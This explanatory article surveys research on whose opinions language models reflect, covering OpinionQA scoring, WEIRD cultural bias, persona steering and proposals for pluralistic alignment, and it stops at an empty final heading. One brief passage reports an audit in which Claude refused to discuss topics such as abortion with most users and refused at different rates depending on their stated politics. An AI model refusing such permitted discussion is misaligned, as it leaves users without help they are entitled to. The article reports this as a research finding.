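# Whose opinions language models reflect, and the case for pluralistic alignment

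## OpinionQA: which Americans a model agrees with

Many questions people ask language models have no correct answer. The public disagrees about abortion, gun control and the death penalty, and any reply, even a refusal, is closer to some people's views than to others'. Since 2023, researchers have been measuring whose views the models' replies most resemble. A field called pluralistic alignment has developed alongside this work, based on the idea that AI systems should serve people with differing values instead of one averaged preference.

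Two stages of training shape a model's answers. In the first, the model learns to predict the next word in a vast body of text, much of it from the internet. The resulting base model continues a passage roughly as the many writers of that text might have, with their differences of opinion. Developers then turn it into an assistant, often through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which raters compare answers and further training rewards the model for the kind they prefer. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that other people, such as project managers and clients, often choose which values those raters should favour.

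Hundreds of millions of people now draft and refine text with AI, according to *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), so a slant in one popular model reaches many people. In two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people, Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues found that writing about a social issue with slanted autocomplete suggestions moved participants' attitudes towards the assistant's position (*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, 2026). Warnings about the slant did not prevent this, according to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*.

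The researchers had built that slant in on purpose, though, and a model's ordinary slant may shift opinions much less. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, had US voters discuss a policy issue with a model. Models instructed to argue one side shifted attitudes by more than 10 percentage points relative to uninstructed models. The uninstructed models had no detectable effect, and the confidence interval excluded even the smallest shift the team had defined in advance as meaningful.

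### From survey answers to a score

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues gave models opinion poll questions to find out whose opinions they match. Their dataset, OpinionQA, contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 polls that the Pew Research Center ran between 2017 and 2021, on subjects including guns, privacy and family life. Pew recruits its panel of about 10,000 people from a random sample of US addresses and makes arrangements for households without internet access, so the answers represent the country reasonably well.

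For each question, the shares of respondents who chose each option form an opinion distribution. The team computed one for all respondents, using Pew's weights to correct for people the sample missed, and one for each of 60 groups. Twelve traits define the groups, including age, religion, income, marital status and party.

The researchers then gave the same poll to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. Four were base models, and the other five had further training meant to bring them closer to what people want. Each prompt lists a question with lettered options, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. To get the model's opinion distribution, the researchers took the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and so on, left out the option of refusing to answer, and rescaled the rest to add up to one. A model that gives A 60% and B 40% is thus treated as a population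 in which 60% of people choose A.

The next step is to compare the model's distribution with a human one. Most Pew options run in order, say from "a great deal" to "not at all", and the comparison should take that order into account. Suppose everyone in a group answers "a great deal". A model that puts all its probability on "a fair amount" is nearly right, and a model that puts it all on "not at all" is badly wrong. Total variation distance is the same for both models because it only measures how much probability is on the wrong options. Wasserstein distance (WD) also measures how far that probability is from the right options. It is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where the work of moving a share of probability is that share multiplied by the number of steps it moves along the scale. WD is therefore larger for the second model.

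With N ordered options, the largest possible distance is N − 1, so the score for one question is 1 − WD/(N − 1). The representativeness score is the average over all questions. It runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means the two distributions are identical on every question.

Suppose people split 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent across a question's four options, and a model puts all its probability on the second. The running totals are 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1 for the people and 0, 1, 1 and 1 for the model. They differ by 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and 0, which add up to a Wasserstein distance of 0.8. The score is 1 − 0.8/3, or about 0.73.

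The score tends to penalize a model more for putting all its weight on one answer than for spreading it evenly, which affects how one should read the results. On this same question, a model that gave each option 25%, using no information about public opinion, would score 0.83, while a model that put everything on the most popular answer would score only 0.67.

### What the nine models matched

Opinions in each of the 60 groups were closer to the overall distribution of US public opinion than any of the nine models' answers were. Most of the models were about as far from the public as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change.

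Scores differ between groups by less than one might expect, but the differences follow a pattern. Below are the scores for two of OpenAI's base models (ada and davinci) and two of its feedback-trained models.

| Group | ada | davinci | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.811 | 0.772 | 0.734 | 0.661 |
| Conservative | 0.810 | 0.773 | 0.748 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.822 | 0.792 | 0.763 | 0.705 |
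| Liberal | 0.798 | 0.774 | 0.767 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.791 | 0.768 | 0.761 | 0.711 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.833 | 0.801 | 0.758 | 0.692 |
| Income $100,000 or more | 0.807 | 0.777 | 0.764 | 0.708 |

The base models' opinions were closest to those of moderates, people with lower incomes, Protestants and Roman Catholics. The opinions of OpenAI's feedback-trained models were closer to those of liberal, well-educated and wealthy people. AI21's feedback-trained model still answered much like a base model, so this kind of training does not always cause the shift.

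On this measure, the training made OpenAI's models a worse match for every group in the table, including liberals. The score for liberals fell by 0.053, from 0.774 with davinci to 0.721 with text-davinci-003, while the score for the very conservative fell by 0.111. The later model leans liberal because it moved further away from some groups than from others.

Much of that loss comes from the model's near-certainty. On most questions, text-davinci-003 put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, including over 99% on approval of Joe Biden. No real group of Americans is so united. To check whether the model had collapsed onto some group's most common answer, Santurkar and colleagues sharpened each group's distribution until that answer dominated, then repeated the comparison on contentious topics. The model's answers were now close to those of liberals and moderates. Comparing only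 top answers would therefore make the model seem to represent Democrats well, even though it leaves out the disagreements among them.

Since an even spread is cheap, a sceptic could say that base models won on vagueness. Newer evidence suggests that their advantage is mostly real. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, compared three recent base models with the assistants built from them on 59 Pew questions about the economy. The models answered in free text, as if in an interview, and another model sorted the answers into Pew's options. By Wasserstein distance the base models came closer to the human answers in every comparison with their assistant versions, and they beat an even spread in 20 of 21 comparisons. Two of the three assistants did worse on average than an even spread would have. (By total variation the base models' record against the even spread was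 a less impressive 11 of 21.)

The assistants retained the underlying knowledge. When the researchers asked directly what percentage of a group held each opinion, the assistants were generally more accurate than their base versions. An assistant may be able to report that a group is split 55 to 45 and still give the same reply nearly every time it answers as a member of that group.

All nine of the 2023 models poorly reflected the opinions of people over 65, widowed people, Mormons and those who often attend religious services. For older people the gap has narrowed, at least when models are asked to estimate a group's answers. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) tested how accurately five newer models could do this for the groups in OpinionQA. Among age groups, average accuracy was still lowest for people over 65, at 82.7 out of 100, compared with 85.1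 for those aged 18 to 29. Claude 3.5, the most accurate of the five, scored 92.1 for the older group and 92.5 for the younger one. Among education groups, it was least accurate for people who had not finished high school, at 88.8.

### Where the lean comes from

The raters are the obvious possible cause. Santurkar and colleagues note that the groups OpenAI's models matched best resemble the raters OpenAI described in its 2022 paper on the method, who were mostly young and college-educated, with almost nobody over 65. The researchers do not conclude that the raters caused the match, because OpenAI has not published who rated answers for its commercial models.

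Because human raters are slow and expensive, developers train a reward model to predict what raters would prefer, then use its scores to train the assistant. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) tested seven openly available reward models on 493 OpinionQA questions. The models ranked the groups in similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.67, which suggests that they share a bias. But they best matched Southerners with little formal education, nearly the reverse of the profile of OpenAI's assistants. None of the seven belonged to OpenAI, so its raters may still have contributed to its assistants' bias. The result is evidence, though, against the idea that learning from human preferences always pulls a model towards the views of educated liberals.

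A controlled experiment shows the mechanism more clearly. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) selected OpinionQA questions that the majorities of two groups answer differently. For Democrats and Republicans, there were 200 such questions. They trained three base models on sets in which one group's share of the answers rose from 0 to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. They also varied the training method, using imitation of the answers either alone or followed by methods that learn from comparisons or rewards.

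All these routes exaggerated the imbalance on questions the training covered. For example, if 70% of the answers in the data were Democratic, a model would side with Democrats more than 70% of the time when it took either group's side. The lean also spread, more weakly, to questions left out of the training. Letting a model reason before answering removed most of the exaggeration but not the lean itself.

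The lean was also sometimes hard to undo. Another round of imitation training on balanced data brought a model back to the middle. But with direct preference optimization, a common method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers, a strongly partisan model returned to the middle only when the new data favoured the other side. If commercial training works similarly, a modest majority among raters could produce a much stronger lean in the finished assistant, and hiring a balanced set of raters later might not reverse it.

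### Asking the model to be someone else

A user who dislikes a model's default views can ask it to answer from another person's point of view, which researchers call steering. Santurkar and colleagues tried this with 22 groups on 500 questions on which the groups often disagree. They described the group to the model through an answer to an earlier survey question, a short biography, or an instruction to pretend to be, say, a Democrat. For each question they counted whichever of the three worked best, which favors the model.

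Steering made every model except ada somewhat more like the groups it was imitating. In most cases, though, all groups gained by about the same amount, so the groups that had been badly matched still trailed the rest, and none of the gaps closed.

Recent assistants respond more strongly to prompts that ask them to answer as a member of a group, and they exaggerate the differences between groups. In the experiment by Grief-Albert and colleagues, the differences between the groups that assistants played were about twice as large as the differences between the real groups, while base models shrank them to about 70% of their true size. The Republicans and Democrats that assistants play are both further from the middle than real ones. *Population Fidelity* (da Silva, Lukk and colleagues, 2026), which used international survey data and a set of models that included GPT-5.6 Terra, found that models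 also often assign differences to the wrong groups.

"Liberal" is only a rough label for these models. Santurkar and colleagues split the questions into 23 topics and found that the group a model matched best overall was also its best match on only 39 to 62% of topics, depending on the model. On religion, the answers of both text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 were closer to those of conservatives. Aldahoul and colleagues found similarly mixed views when they compared 43 models with a national sample of voters. A single model could be to the left of committed Democrats on one topic and to the right of committed Republicans on another, and a moderate average could hide both. Many voters also hold such a mix of views, so inconsistency alone does not make a model unlike the public.

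### Does the pattern hold for newer models?

Santurkar and colleagues describe the limits of their 2023 results. The findings held when they reworded the prompts and reordered the options, but every question was multiple choice, whereas most people write to models in their own words. All the respondents lived in the United States, so the results don't show how models compare with people elsewhere. The researchers also offer OpinionQA as a probe and warn developers against blindly optimising for it. A model that matched public opinion perfectly would reproduce the public's prejudices, and no single set of answers can match both Democrats and Republicans on abortion. Researchers working on pluralistic alignment debate whether developers should still try to make models more representative.

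The models are now obsolete, but their lean persisted for some time in later ones. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, 2026) tested GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in 2025, on 1,506 of the Pew questions, using nearly the same measure. GPT-4.1 scored 0.717 for liberals and 0.660 for conservatives, compared with 0.721 and 0.683 for text-davinci-003.

The lean was also easy to shift. Graham and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on just 200 economics questions with right-leaning answers in dry academic prose. The gap between its scores for Democrats and Republicans fell from 0.047 to 0.008 because its match with Republicans rose from 0.662 to 0.703, while its match with Democrats stayed at 0.71. A company that adapts a model to its own documents could change the model's politics without intending to.

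The best evidence on more recent models comes from a study that didn't use multiple-choice questions. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 200 prompts from Reddit posts on 20 divisive US issues and had five models answer them. They then recruited 7,434 Americans, who gave their own position on an issue and rated an answer without knowing which model had written it. Average approval, on a scale from 0 to 1, was as follows.

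| Default answers from | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Llama Maverick | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

People can approve of an answer that does not share their view, so approval differs from agreement. Still, four of the five models got higher approval from liberals than from conservatives, in free-text answers to prompts that sound like those of real users. A general distrust of AI among conservatives does not explain this gap, because when GPT 5.4 wrote one paragraph for each side, approval was 0.68 among conservatives and 0.69 among liberals. As in 2023, the direction depended on the issue. Most default answers on school vouchers and on legal protection for hate speech did better with conservatives. Grok's average approval was even between the two groups, but its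 answers did better with liberals on abortion and with conservatives on deportation.

Models also refuse to answer in free conversation, which they rarely do in the multiple-choice format. The feedback-trained models of 2023 refused as few as 1 to 2% of the Pew questions. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), researchers scripted users who were identical except for their stated politics and had them ask assistants about topics such as abortion and Catalan independence. Claude refused to engage with most of these users, though it engaged more often with conservatives, without adopting their views. OpinionQA's main score leaves refusals out, so it would miss both how often Claude refused and how its refusals varied with users' politics.

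## "Which Humans?": comparing models with people in 65 countries

OpinionQA compares models only with Americans, who are unusual by world standards. Psychologists call societies like theirs WEIRD: Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic. Joseph Henrich and two colleagues popularized the label in 2010, when they argued that psychologists had studied mostly people from such societies and presented the results as facts about human beings. On average, people in WEIRD societies are more individualistic and more trusting of strangers than people elsewhere, and they conform less and show less respect for authority.

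Henrich, Atari, Xue and two co-authors made the same complaint about AI research in *Which Humans?* (2023). They point out that AI researchers compare models with "humans" without saying which humans they mean. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, for example, claimed "human-level performance" on some exams, and other researchers had found "human" personalities and values in language models. In a 2026 interview with IT Brief Australia, Atari advised people in industry to "be allergic to the term human".

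### Similarity falls with distance from the United States

Researchers usually use the World Values Survey for comparisons like this. It covers 120 countries and territories with over 90% of the world's population, according to *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023). Interviewers ask people, mostly in their homes, about religion, family, trust, corruption and other topics. Atari and colleagues used the 2017 to 2022 round, which has answers from 94,278 people in 65 nations. They asked OpenAI's GPT the survey questions and sampled 1,000 responses to each, about the number of people surveyed in a country. After they cleaned the data, 262 variables remained.

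"Which Humans?" correlates each country's average answers with GPT's across all the variables. The correlation is high if GPT's ratings are high where that country's are high and low where they are low. The paper then compares these correlations with a published measure of each country's cultural distance from the United States, which is available for 49 of the 65 countries.

The correlation was −.70, so the further a nation is culturally from the United States, the less its people's answers tend to resemble GPT's. Cultural distance accounts for about half the variation between nations in this resemblance. Similarity to GPT correlated even more strongly with national income per person and with the United Nations' Human Development Index (.85 for each). Since the five WEIRD traits tend to occur together, these figures can't show whether Western culture or wealth matters more.

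A separate analysis grouped the countries by how similar their answers were. GPT was closest to the United States and Uruguay, then to a cluster that included Canada, Great Britain, Australia, Germany and the Netherlands. It was furthest from Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. But GPT did not answer like a typical American, since it was an outlier from every human population on two of the main dimensions along which the answers varied.

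Atari and colleagues also tested whether the pattern extends beyond opinions. In the triad task, a person sees three words, such as "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", and picks the two most closely related. Hair and beard belong to the same category, while hair and shampoo are used together. People in WEIRD societies choose by category more often than other people do. The team gave GPT a set of 20 triads 1,100 times and compared its answers with those of 31 human populations. GPT's answers were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. Nearly all the human answers came from the website yourmorals.org, so the comparison is with internet users in each country and probably understates how much people differ.

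The last test used sentences that begin "I am…". WEIRD people tend to complete them with personal attributes ("I am hard-working"), while people elsewhere more often mention family ties and social roles. When the researchers asked GPT to list ten ways an average person might complete the sentence, it mostly gave personal attributes. The human participants had described themselves, whereas GPT was describing an average person. The result therefore shows that GPT portrays the average person as WEIRD, even though most people are not.

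### Newer models on the map of values

Researchers often reduce the World Values Survey to a map with two axes, named after the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel. One axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and the other from "survival" values, which put economic and physical security first, to "self-expression" values such as tolerance and political participation. Ten questions determine a country's position, according to *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026), and that position is the weighted average of the scores of the country's respondents.

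*Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) lists which answers count towards each end of the scales. Someone who considers God very important and abortion never justifiable scores as traditional. Someone who is wary of trusting people, would not sign a petition and thinks homosexuality is never justifiable scores towards the survival end.

In 2026, three years after *Which Humans?*, *The Economist* gave the survey to 25 frontier models. According to *More biases of AI models* (2026), a post on the blog Why Evolution Is True that quotes the article at length, most Western liberal democracies were in the corner of the resulting map for secular and self-expression values. Most of the models still resembled these countries, but were even further into that corner. The exception was Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, which scored high on self-expression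 but was much more traditional on the other axis.

Models' descriptions of people in general are also still off-centre. In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) asked four recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, how "a population of adults" would answer the ten questions, without naming a country. On their version of the map, countries are on average 0.40 units from the centre. The populations the models described were on average between 0.49 and 0.62 units from the real countries, so guessing the centre every time would have been more accurate.

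### Differences within countries

A national average hides disagreement within the country. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) compared models with both countries and individuals. They used the 2023–24 European Social Survey, which has answers from 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel, partly because models may have memorised the questions and published results of the World Values Survey. They asked ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek 47 questions, 20 times each, and took each model's most common answer to each question. A person's score for a model, from 0 to 1, is the average closeness of their answers to the model's.

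Across the ten models, people in Sweden scored highest and people in Bulgaria lowest, 0.09 apart. Among religious groups, Protestants scored 0.051 higher than Muslims. The gap between those most and least comfortable with their household income was 0.039, and the gap between women and men was only about 0.01. People with more education also matched better. The WEIRD pattern therefore reappears among the inhabitants of one of the WEIRDest regions in the world. (It has exceptions. People living on farms or in the countryside matched the models better than city dwellers did.)

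To check whether Bulgaria scores low only because its people are poorer or less educated than Sweden's, Wightman and colleagues reweighted the national samples so that each had roughly the same mix of ages, incomes, religions and so on. The differences between countries barely shrank. In a further analysis, country alone predicted people's scores about as well as 15 personal traits combined. Country and traits together accounted for 28 to 43% of the variation between individuals, depending on the model. The rest, more than half, was variation between people of the same country and background.

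How much country matters depends on the questions, though. For most of the models, it mattered much less on a subset of 21 questions about abstract personal values. The full set also covers topics such as trust in institutions and gay rights, where a country's politics and media may affect the answers. A researcher who wants to show that models do or don't have a national slant therefore has some freedom to choose questions that support that conclusion.

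The models' overall scores can also be misleading. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 0.745, but it often chose the middle of the scale, which is never very far from anyone's answer.

### Is the training text the cause?

Atari and colleagues call their explanation for this "WEIRD in, WEIRD out". The internet text in the training data is mostly in English and mostly from people in WEIRD societies. The roughly 3.6 billion people who had no internet access in 2023 contribute almost nothing to that text.

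The text GPT was trained on is a plausible explanation, but the study did not test it by comparing models trained on different text. It measured only how closely GPT's answers resembled people's. Similarity to GPT did rise with the share of a country's people who use the internet (a correlation of .69), as the explanation predicts, but it rose even more closely with income. Later training could produce the same pattern, because companies and their raters decide what counts as a harmful answer, and societies disagree about that.

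There is now better evidence that the training text matters. Why Evolution Is True reports that *The Economist* also tested Talkie, a model trained only on text from before 1931. Talkie's answers rated God as extremely important, described it as "very proud to be a citizen of Great Britain" and favoured law and order more than those of any of the frontier models. The same article describes work by Hannah Waight and co-authors, who put political questions to GPT-3.5 and other models in English and 37 other languages. The less free a country's media, the more the answers in its language favoured its government, compared with the answers in English.

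These results show that training text can shift a model's values, but not that it accounts for the whole WEIRD pattern. One finding from Europe fits that explanation poorly. People who spend the most time online matched the models well, as one would expect if they wrote more of the training text, but so did people who spend little or no time online. Wightman and colleagues don't explain why.

### How much depends on the way the question is put

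A person who opposes abortion will usually still oppose it if the pollster lists the options in reverse. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested whether five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are similarly stable. It used 180 survey questions with answers from 15 countries and changed only the presentation, either by reversing the order of the options or by asking for the answer's text instead of its number.

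The standard deviation between the 15 countries was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the changes in presentation often moved a model's answers by more than that. A researcher who listed the options in reverse order could therefore find the model close to different countries.

Khan and colleagues also found instability when they tested values indirectly. They had the models judge pairs of job application letters, rewritten to express contrasting values such as individualism and collectivism. Requiring a model to explain itself before rating the letters moved its preference between long-term and short-term outlooks by 0.77 on a scale from −1 to 1, but moved its preference between different attitudes to hierarchy by only 0.015.

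Researchers had earlier claimed that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality, after making it choose between saving people in one country and people in another. When Khan and colleagues added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison.

They also tested whether a model's answers on some cultural traits predict its answers on others. They used a standard survey that describes countries on six dimensions, such as individualism and attitude to hierarchy, and had models answer it as people from 65 countries. Then they sorted the countries into clusters, first by all six dimensions and then by fewer. Clusters based on only one or two dimensions matched those based on all six hardly better than chance. The same was true of the real human data, so the result mainly shows the risk of describing any culture or model from a handful of questions, rather than a defect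 in language models. That risk is considerable for the two-axis map, which is based on ten questions.

In the third test, steering, the team told each model to answer as a person from a given country and compared its answers with that country's real ones. With a prompt from earlier research, the distance between models and people was on average 6.14 times the distance between the people of two different countries. With a prompt that software had optimised for the task, it was still 1.94 times, so people from another country were on average a better guide to a country's opinions than a model imitating its people.

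Part of that gap may come from the answer format, because a model that picks one option can't match a country average that falls between two. Daryani and colleagues instead asked their models to estimate what share of a country's people would choose each option. Naming the country brought the models to within 0.15 to 0.24 units of its latest surveyed position, on the map where the average country is 0.40 units from the centre. They also cite evidence that such estimates hardly change with the wording of the prompt, with correlations above 0.96 between versions. Their four models are also newer, so the format may not explain all of the improvement.

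Even so, the models' accuracy varies by country, and their picture of countries is somewhat out of date. They placed Iran most accurately and Thailand least. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were also among the five worst, so models are not always most accurate for rich, educated countries. When Daryani and colleagues named the year as well, the models captured only about half to two-thirds of the change in the ten countries whose values had moved steadily in one direction. For the six countries where the trend had reversed, the models reproduced the reversal in only 4 of 24 cases.

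The exact order of countries in *Which Humans?* therefore deserves little trust, including Uruguay's place beside the United States. The triad and "I am…" results are also weaker than they look. Atari and colleagues ran each task 1,100 times, but repeating one prompt shows only how much the answers vary by chance, not how they would change with different wording. And because one cultural trait is a poor guide to another, two tasks are weak evidence that models have a WEIRD psychology in general.

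The main result holds up better. It draws on 262 variables, and there is no obvious reason why an arbitrary choice of format would favour rich countries' answers over poor countries'. Other teams have since found the same tilt with different models and, in Europe, with a different survey. Khan and colleagues caution against reading their work as proof that such evaluations are fundamentally invalid.

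Researchers can also study models' values without surveys. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (2026) measured the values that Claude expressed in 300,000 real conversations. It compares these values across Claude models and languages, but comparing them with the values of human populations would require similar data from people.

### Would a less WEIRD model be better?

In *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025) argue that correcting the WEIRD tilt has a drawback. They put World Values Survey questions to five older models, ranked countries by their similarity to each model, and measured how closely those rankings matched the countries' rankings on each WEIRD trait. They then had three models judge whether each answer conflicted with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights or with regional charters from Asia, the Arab world and Africa.

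| Model | Correlation with "Western" | Correlation with "Democratic" | Answers in conflict with Universal Declaration | Answers in conflict with Southeast Asian (ASEAN) declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 13.9% | 16.7% |
| GPT-4 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 11.9% | 13.5% |
| Llama-3 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 14.7% | 15.8% |
| Qwen | 0.14 | 0.30 | 14.0% | 13.7% |
| BLOOM | 0.11 | 0.30 | 15.6% | 14.2% |

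Zhou and colleagues report that the less WEIRD models, BLOOM and Qwen, gave more culturally varied answers, but those answers were 2% to 4% more likely to conflict with human rights. BLOOM, for instance, agreed that a man who cannot father children is not a real man.

The table supports this only when those two models are compared with GPT-4. The researchers themselves describe GPT-3.5 as the most WEIRD of the five models, yet it conflicted with the Universal Declaration about as often as Qwen did. It did worse than both Qwen and BLOOM under the Southeast Asian declaration. With only five models, GPT-4's good record could easily have another cause.

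The judging is also imprecise. The three judges were GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM, so each judged its own answers as well as the others'. They agreed with the human verdicts on 91% of a sample of 150 answers, and a 9% error rate is large compared with differences of 2 to 4 points. Some of the conflicts come from answers that describe a practice without endorsing it. When GPT-4 answered that opposition candidates are "fairly often" prevented from running in elections, the judges counted it as a violation of political rights, though the question was only about how often this happens.

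The human answers are better evidence of a trade-off than the models' answers. When asked whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, 91% of respondents in New Zealand chose "never", compared with 23% in Tajikistan. A model that faithfully represented Tajik opinion on that question would usually have to say that wife-beating is at least sometimes justifiable.

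## The roadmap to pluralistic alignment: three ways to represent many views

A model that faithfully repeats Tajik opinion is pluralistic in only one sense. In *Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) defined three senses and urged developers to build models that fit them. Santurkar and colleagues offered OpinionQA only as a way to measure models, but Sorensen and colleagues think that in many cases developers should also try to raise such scores.

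Their case is partly technical. RLHF fits a model to the average preference, so it treats disagreement between raters as noise even when their values differ. If six raters in ten want blunt answers about a medical diagnosis and four want gentle ones, the model may learn to be blunt with everyone. Users also need to customise models, and a model fixed to one outlook is of little use to people who don't share it. Finally, Sorensen and colleagues consider diversity valuable in itself. Many societies hold accepting competing values as a core value, and people deliberate better when they meet a range of ideas.

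Some of these reasons call for different models. Customisation requires a model that takes whichever side the user asks for, while better deliberation requires one that shows users the other sides.

### One question, three kinds of answer

In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 60 Americans whether the government should strictly regulate carbon emissions or let companies emit so that the economy grows. They grouped the participants by how they voted on one another's answers. Forty-nine wanted strict rules, eight wanted no regulation, and three wanted regulation balanced against its economic cost.

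Overton pluralism means giving the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the "Overton window", the political science term for the ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a significant share of the population would agree with it. An Overton-pluralistic model would set out all three positions on carbon in a single reply.

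A steerably pluralistic model answers faithfully from a perspective the user names, such as that of a group, a value or a school of thought. If the user asks for the view of someone who puts economic growth first, the model gives arguments against regulation and doesn't return to its default opinion.

A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. If asked 60 times how to regulate carbon, it would favour strict rules about 49 times, no regulation 8 times and a balance 3 times, though each reply could be entirely one-sided.

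A single model may not be able to provide all three kinds of pluralism at once, and different uses call for different kinds. Overton pluralism suits advice, steerable pluralism suits help with writing, and distributional pluralism suits researchers who want to test a survey on a model before paying human respondents.

A model that always lists several views may create a false balance between a well-supported position and a weak one. Sorensen and colleagues partly avoid this by setting apart questions with a correct answer, which they define as one that can be conclusively verified or that an overwhelming majority of people from all backgrounds would accept. This covers whether carbon dioxide warms the planet, but not how strict emissions rules should be. They also suggest that models state how much support each view has. But their definition still accepts popularity in place of evidence,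 so a common misconception could count as reasonable.

Somebody therefore has to decide where the window ends. Sorensen and colleagues propose polling people and setting a minimum level of support, with further restrictions for safety. A 10% minimum would remove from the carbon window the people who wanted a balance, who are only 5% of the sample, and keep the two opposing camps. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) argues that developers should start from a non-negotiable floor and allow pluralism only above it, and accepts that this rules out a vast array of preferences that people actually have. A floor would exclude the most harmful views, but most political disputes are between positions it would allow.

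The main danger of steerable pluralism is stereotyping. A broad label such as "Republican" can hide differences among the people it describes, and Grief-Albert and colleagues found that assistants exaggerate party differences when they play members of a party. Naming a value instead of a group may help. Poole-Dayan and colleagues cite later work by Sorensen in which descriptions of people's values predicted their ratings better than demographic traits did. Developers must also decide which perspectives to refuse, since few would want a model that users can steer into hate speech.

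A distributionally pluralistic model reproduces harmful views in proportion to their popularity. Sorensen and colleagues suggest limiting it to reasonable answers, but this gives up some distributional pluralism. On the Tajik question about wife-beating, for example, the model would drop the answers that justify it and so would no longer match Tajik opinion.

### Benchmarks, and values that can't be traded off

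Sorensen and colleagues also propose three kinds of benchmark. A multi-objective benchmark scores a model separately on each goal, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. A trade-off steerable benchmark tests whether users can set one model to different balances between such goals. A jury-pluralistic benchmark estimates how each member of a chosen group would rate an answer, then combines the ratings by a stated rule. If three jurors rate one answer 9, 9 and 1 and another 6, 6 and 6, the first has the higher average, but the second wins if the rule ranks answers by their lowest rating.

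Trade-off and jury benchmarks both assume that one value can be weighed against another. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that many philosophers reject this assumption. These philosophers hold that values such as liberty and equality can't be compared on a common scale, even in principle.

*The Specification Trap* (2025), which draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, extends the objection to systems that keep their goals separate. A developer can find every option that can't be improved on one value without getting worse on another. But the system still has to act on one of them, so it must weight the values after all, choose arbitrarily, or ask a person every time. This is a serious problem for an AI agent making decisions, but less serious for an assistant answering a question, because the assistant can describe the conflict and leave the choice to the reader.

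### Does assistant training remove variety?

Sorensen and colleagues suspected that turning a base model into an assistant makes it less distributionally pluralistic. A base model should learn to give different answers to a question in roughly the same proportions as people on the internet do, but nothing in the later training preserves those proportions.

To test this, they compared base models with the assistants built from them on questions from international opinion surveys. Their measure, the Jensen-Shannon distance, is 0 for identical answer distributions and grows as the distributions diverge. For Google's Gemma 7B, the distance from Americans' answers was 0.36 before assistant training and 0.52 after it. Japanese and American answers are 0.26 apart, so the assistant's answers were twice as far from Americans' answers as Japanese people's answers are.

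The distance rose for every pair of models on these surveys, though GPT-3's distance from Americans rose only from 0.40 to 0.42. On a personality test, GPT-3's distance fell from 0.60 to 0.44. OpenAI had withdrawn the original models by then, and the researchers couldn't confirm that the two they compared were a base model and its assistant. All of these models are now old, but Grief-Albert and colleagues found a similar loss in recent ones.

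However, when a model's answers to a question become more alike, each answer can include more views. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, put 434 controversial yes-or-no questions to the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B, five times each. The chat model's answers to the same question shared about twice as much wording as the base model's and were 11 times as long. The base model mostly answered yes or no, while most of the chat model's answers presented both sides.

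Lake and colleagues also used 50 open-ended questions to check whether the training had removed anything useful. When a base model's answer contained something missing from the chat model's answer, GPT-4, acting as judge, tended to rate the base answer as unhelpful.

After assistant training, a single answer may therefore show a reader more of the debate than before, but a researcher simulating a survey still loses the variety of answers. The evidence for the gain also comes only from questions where "both" is the broadest possible answer. Poole-Dayan and colleagues object that such questions are unrealistic, and an answer that gave "both sides" on carbon could still leave out the people who wanted a balance.

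### How much of the range do models cover?

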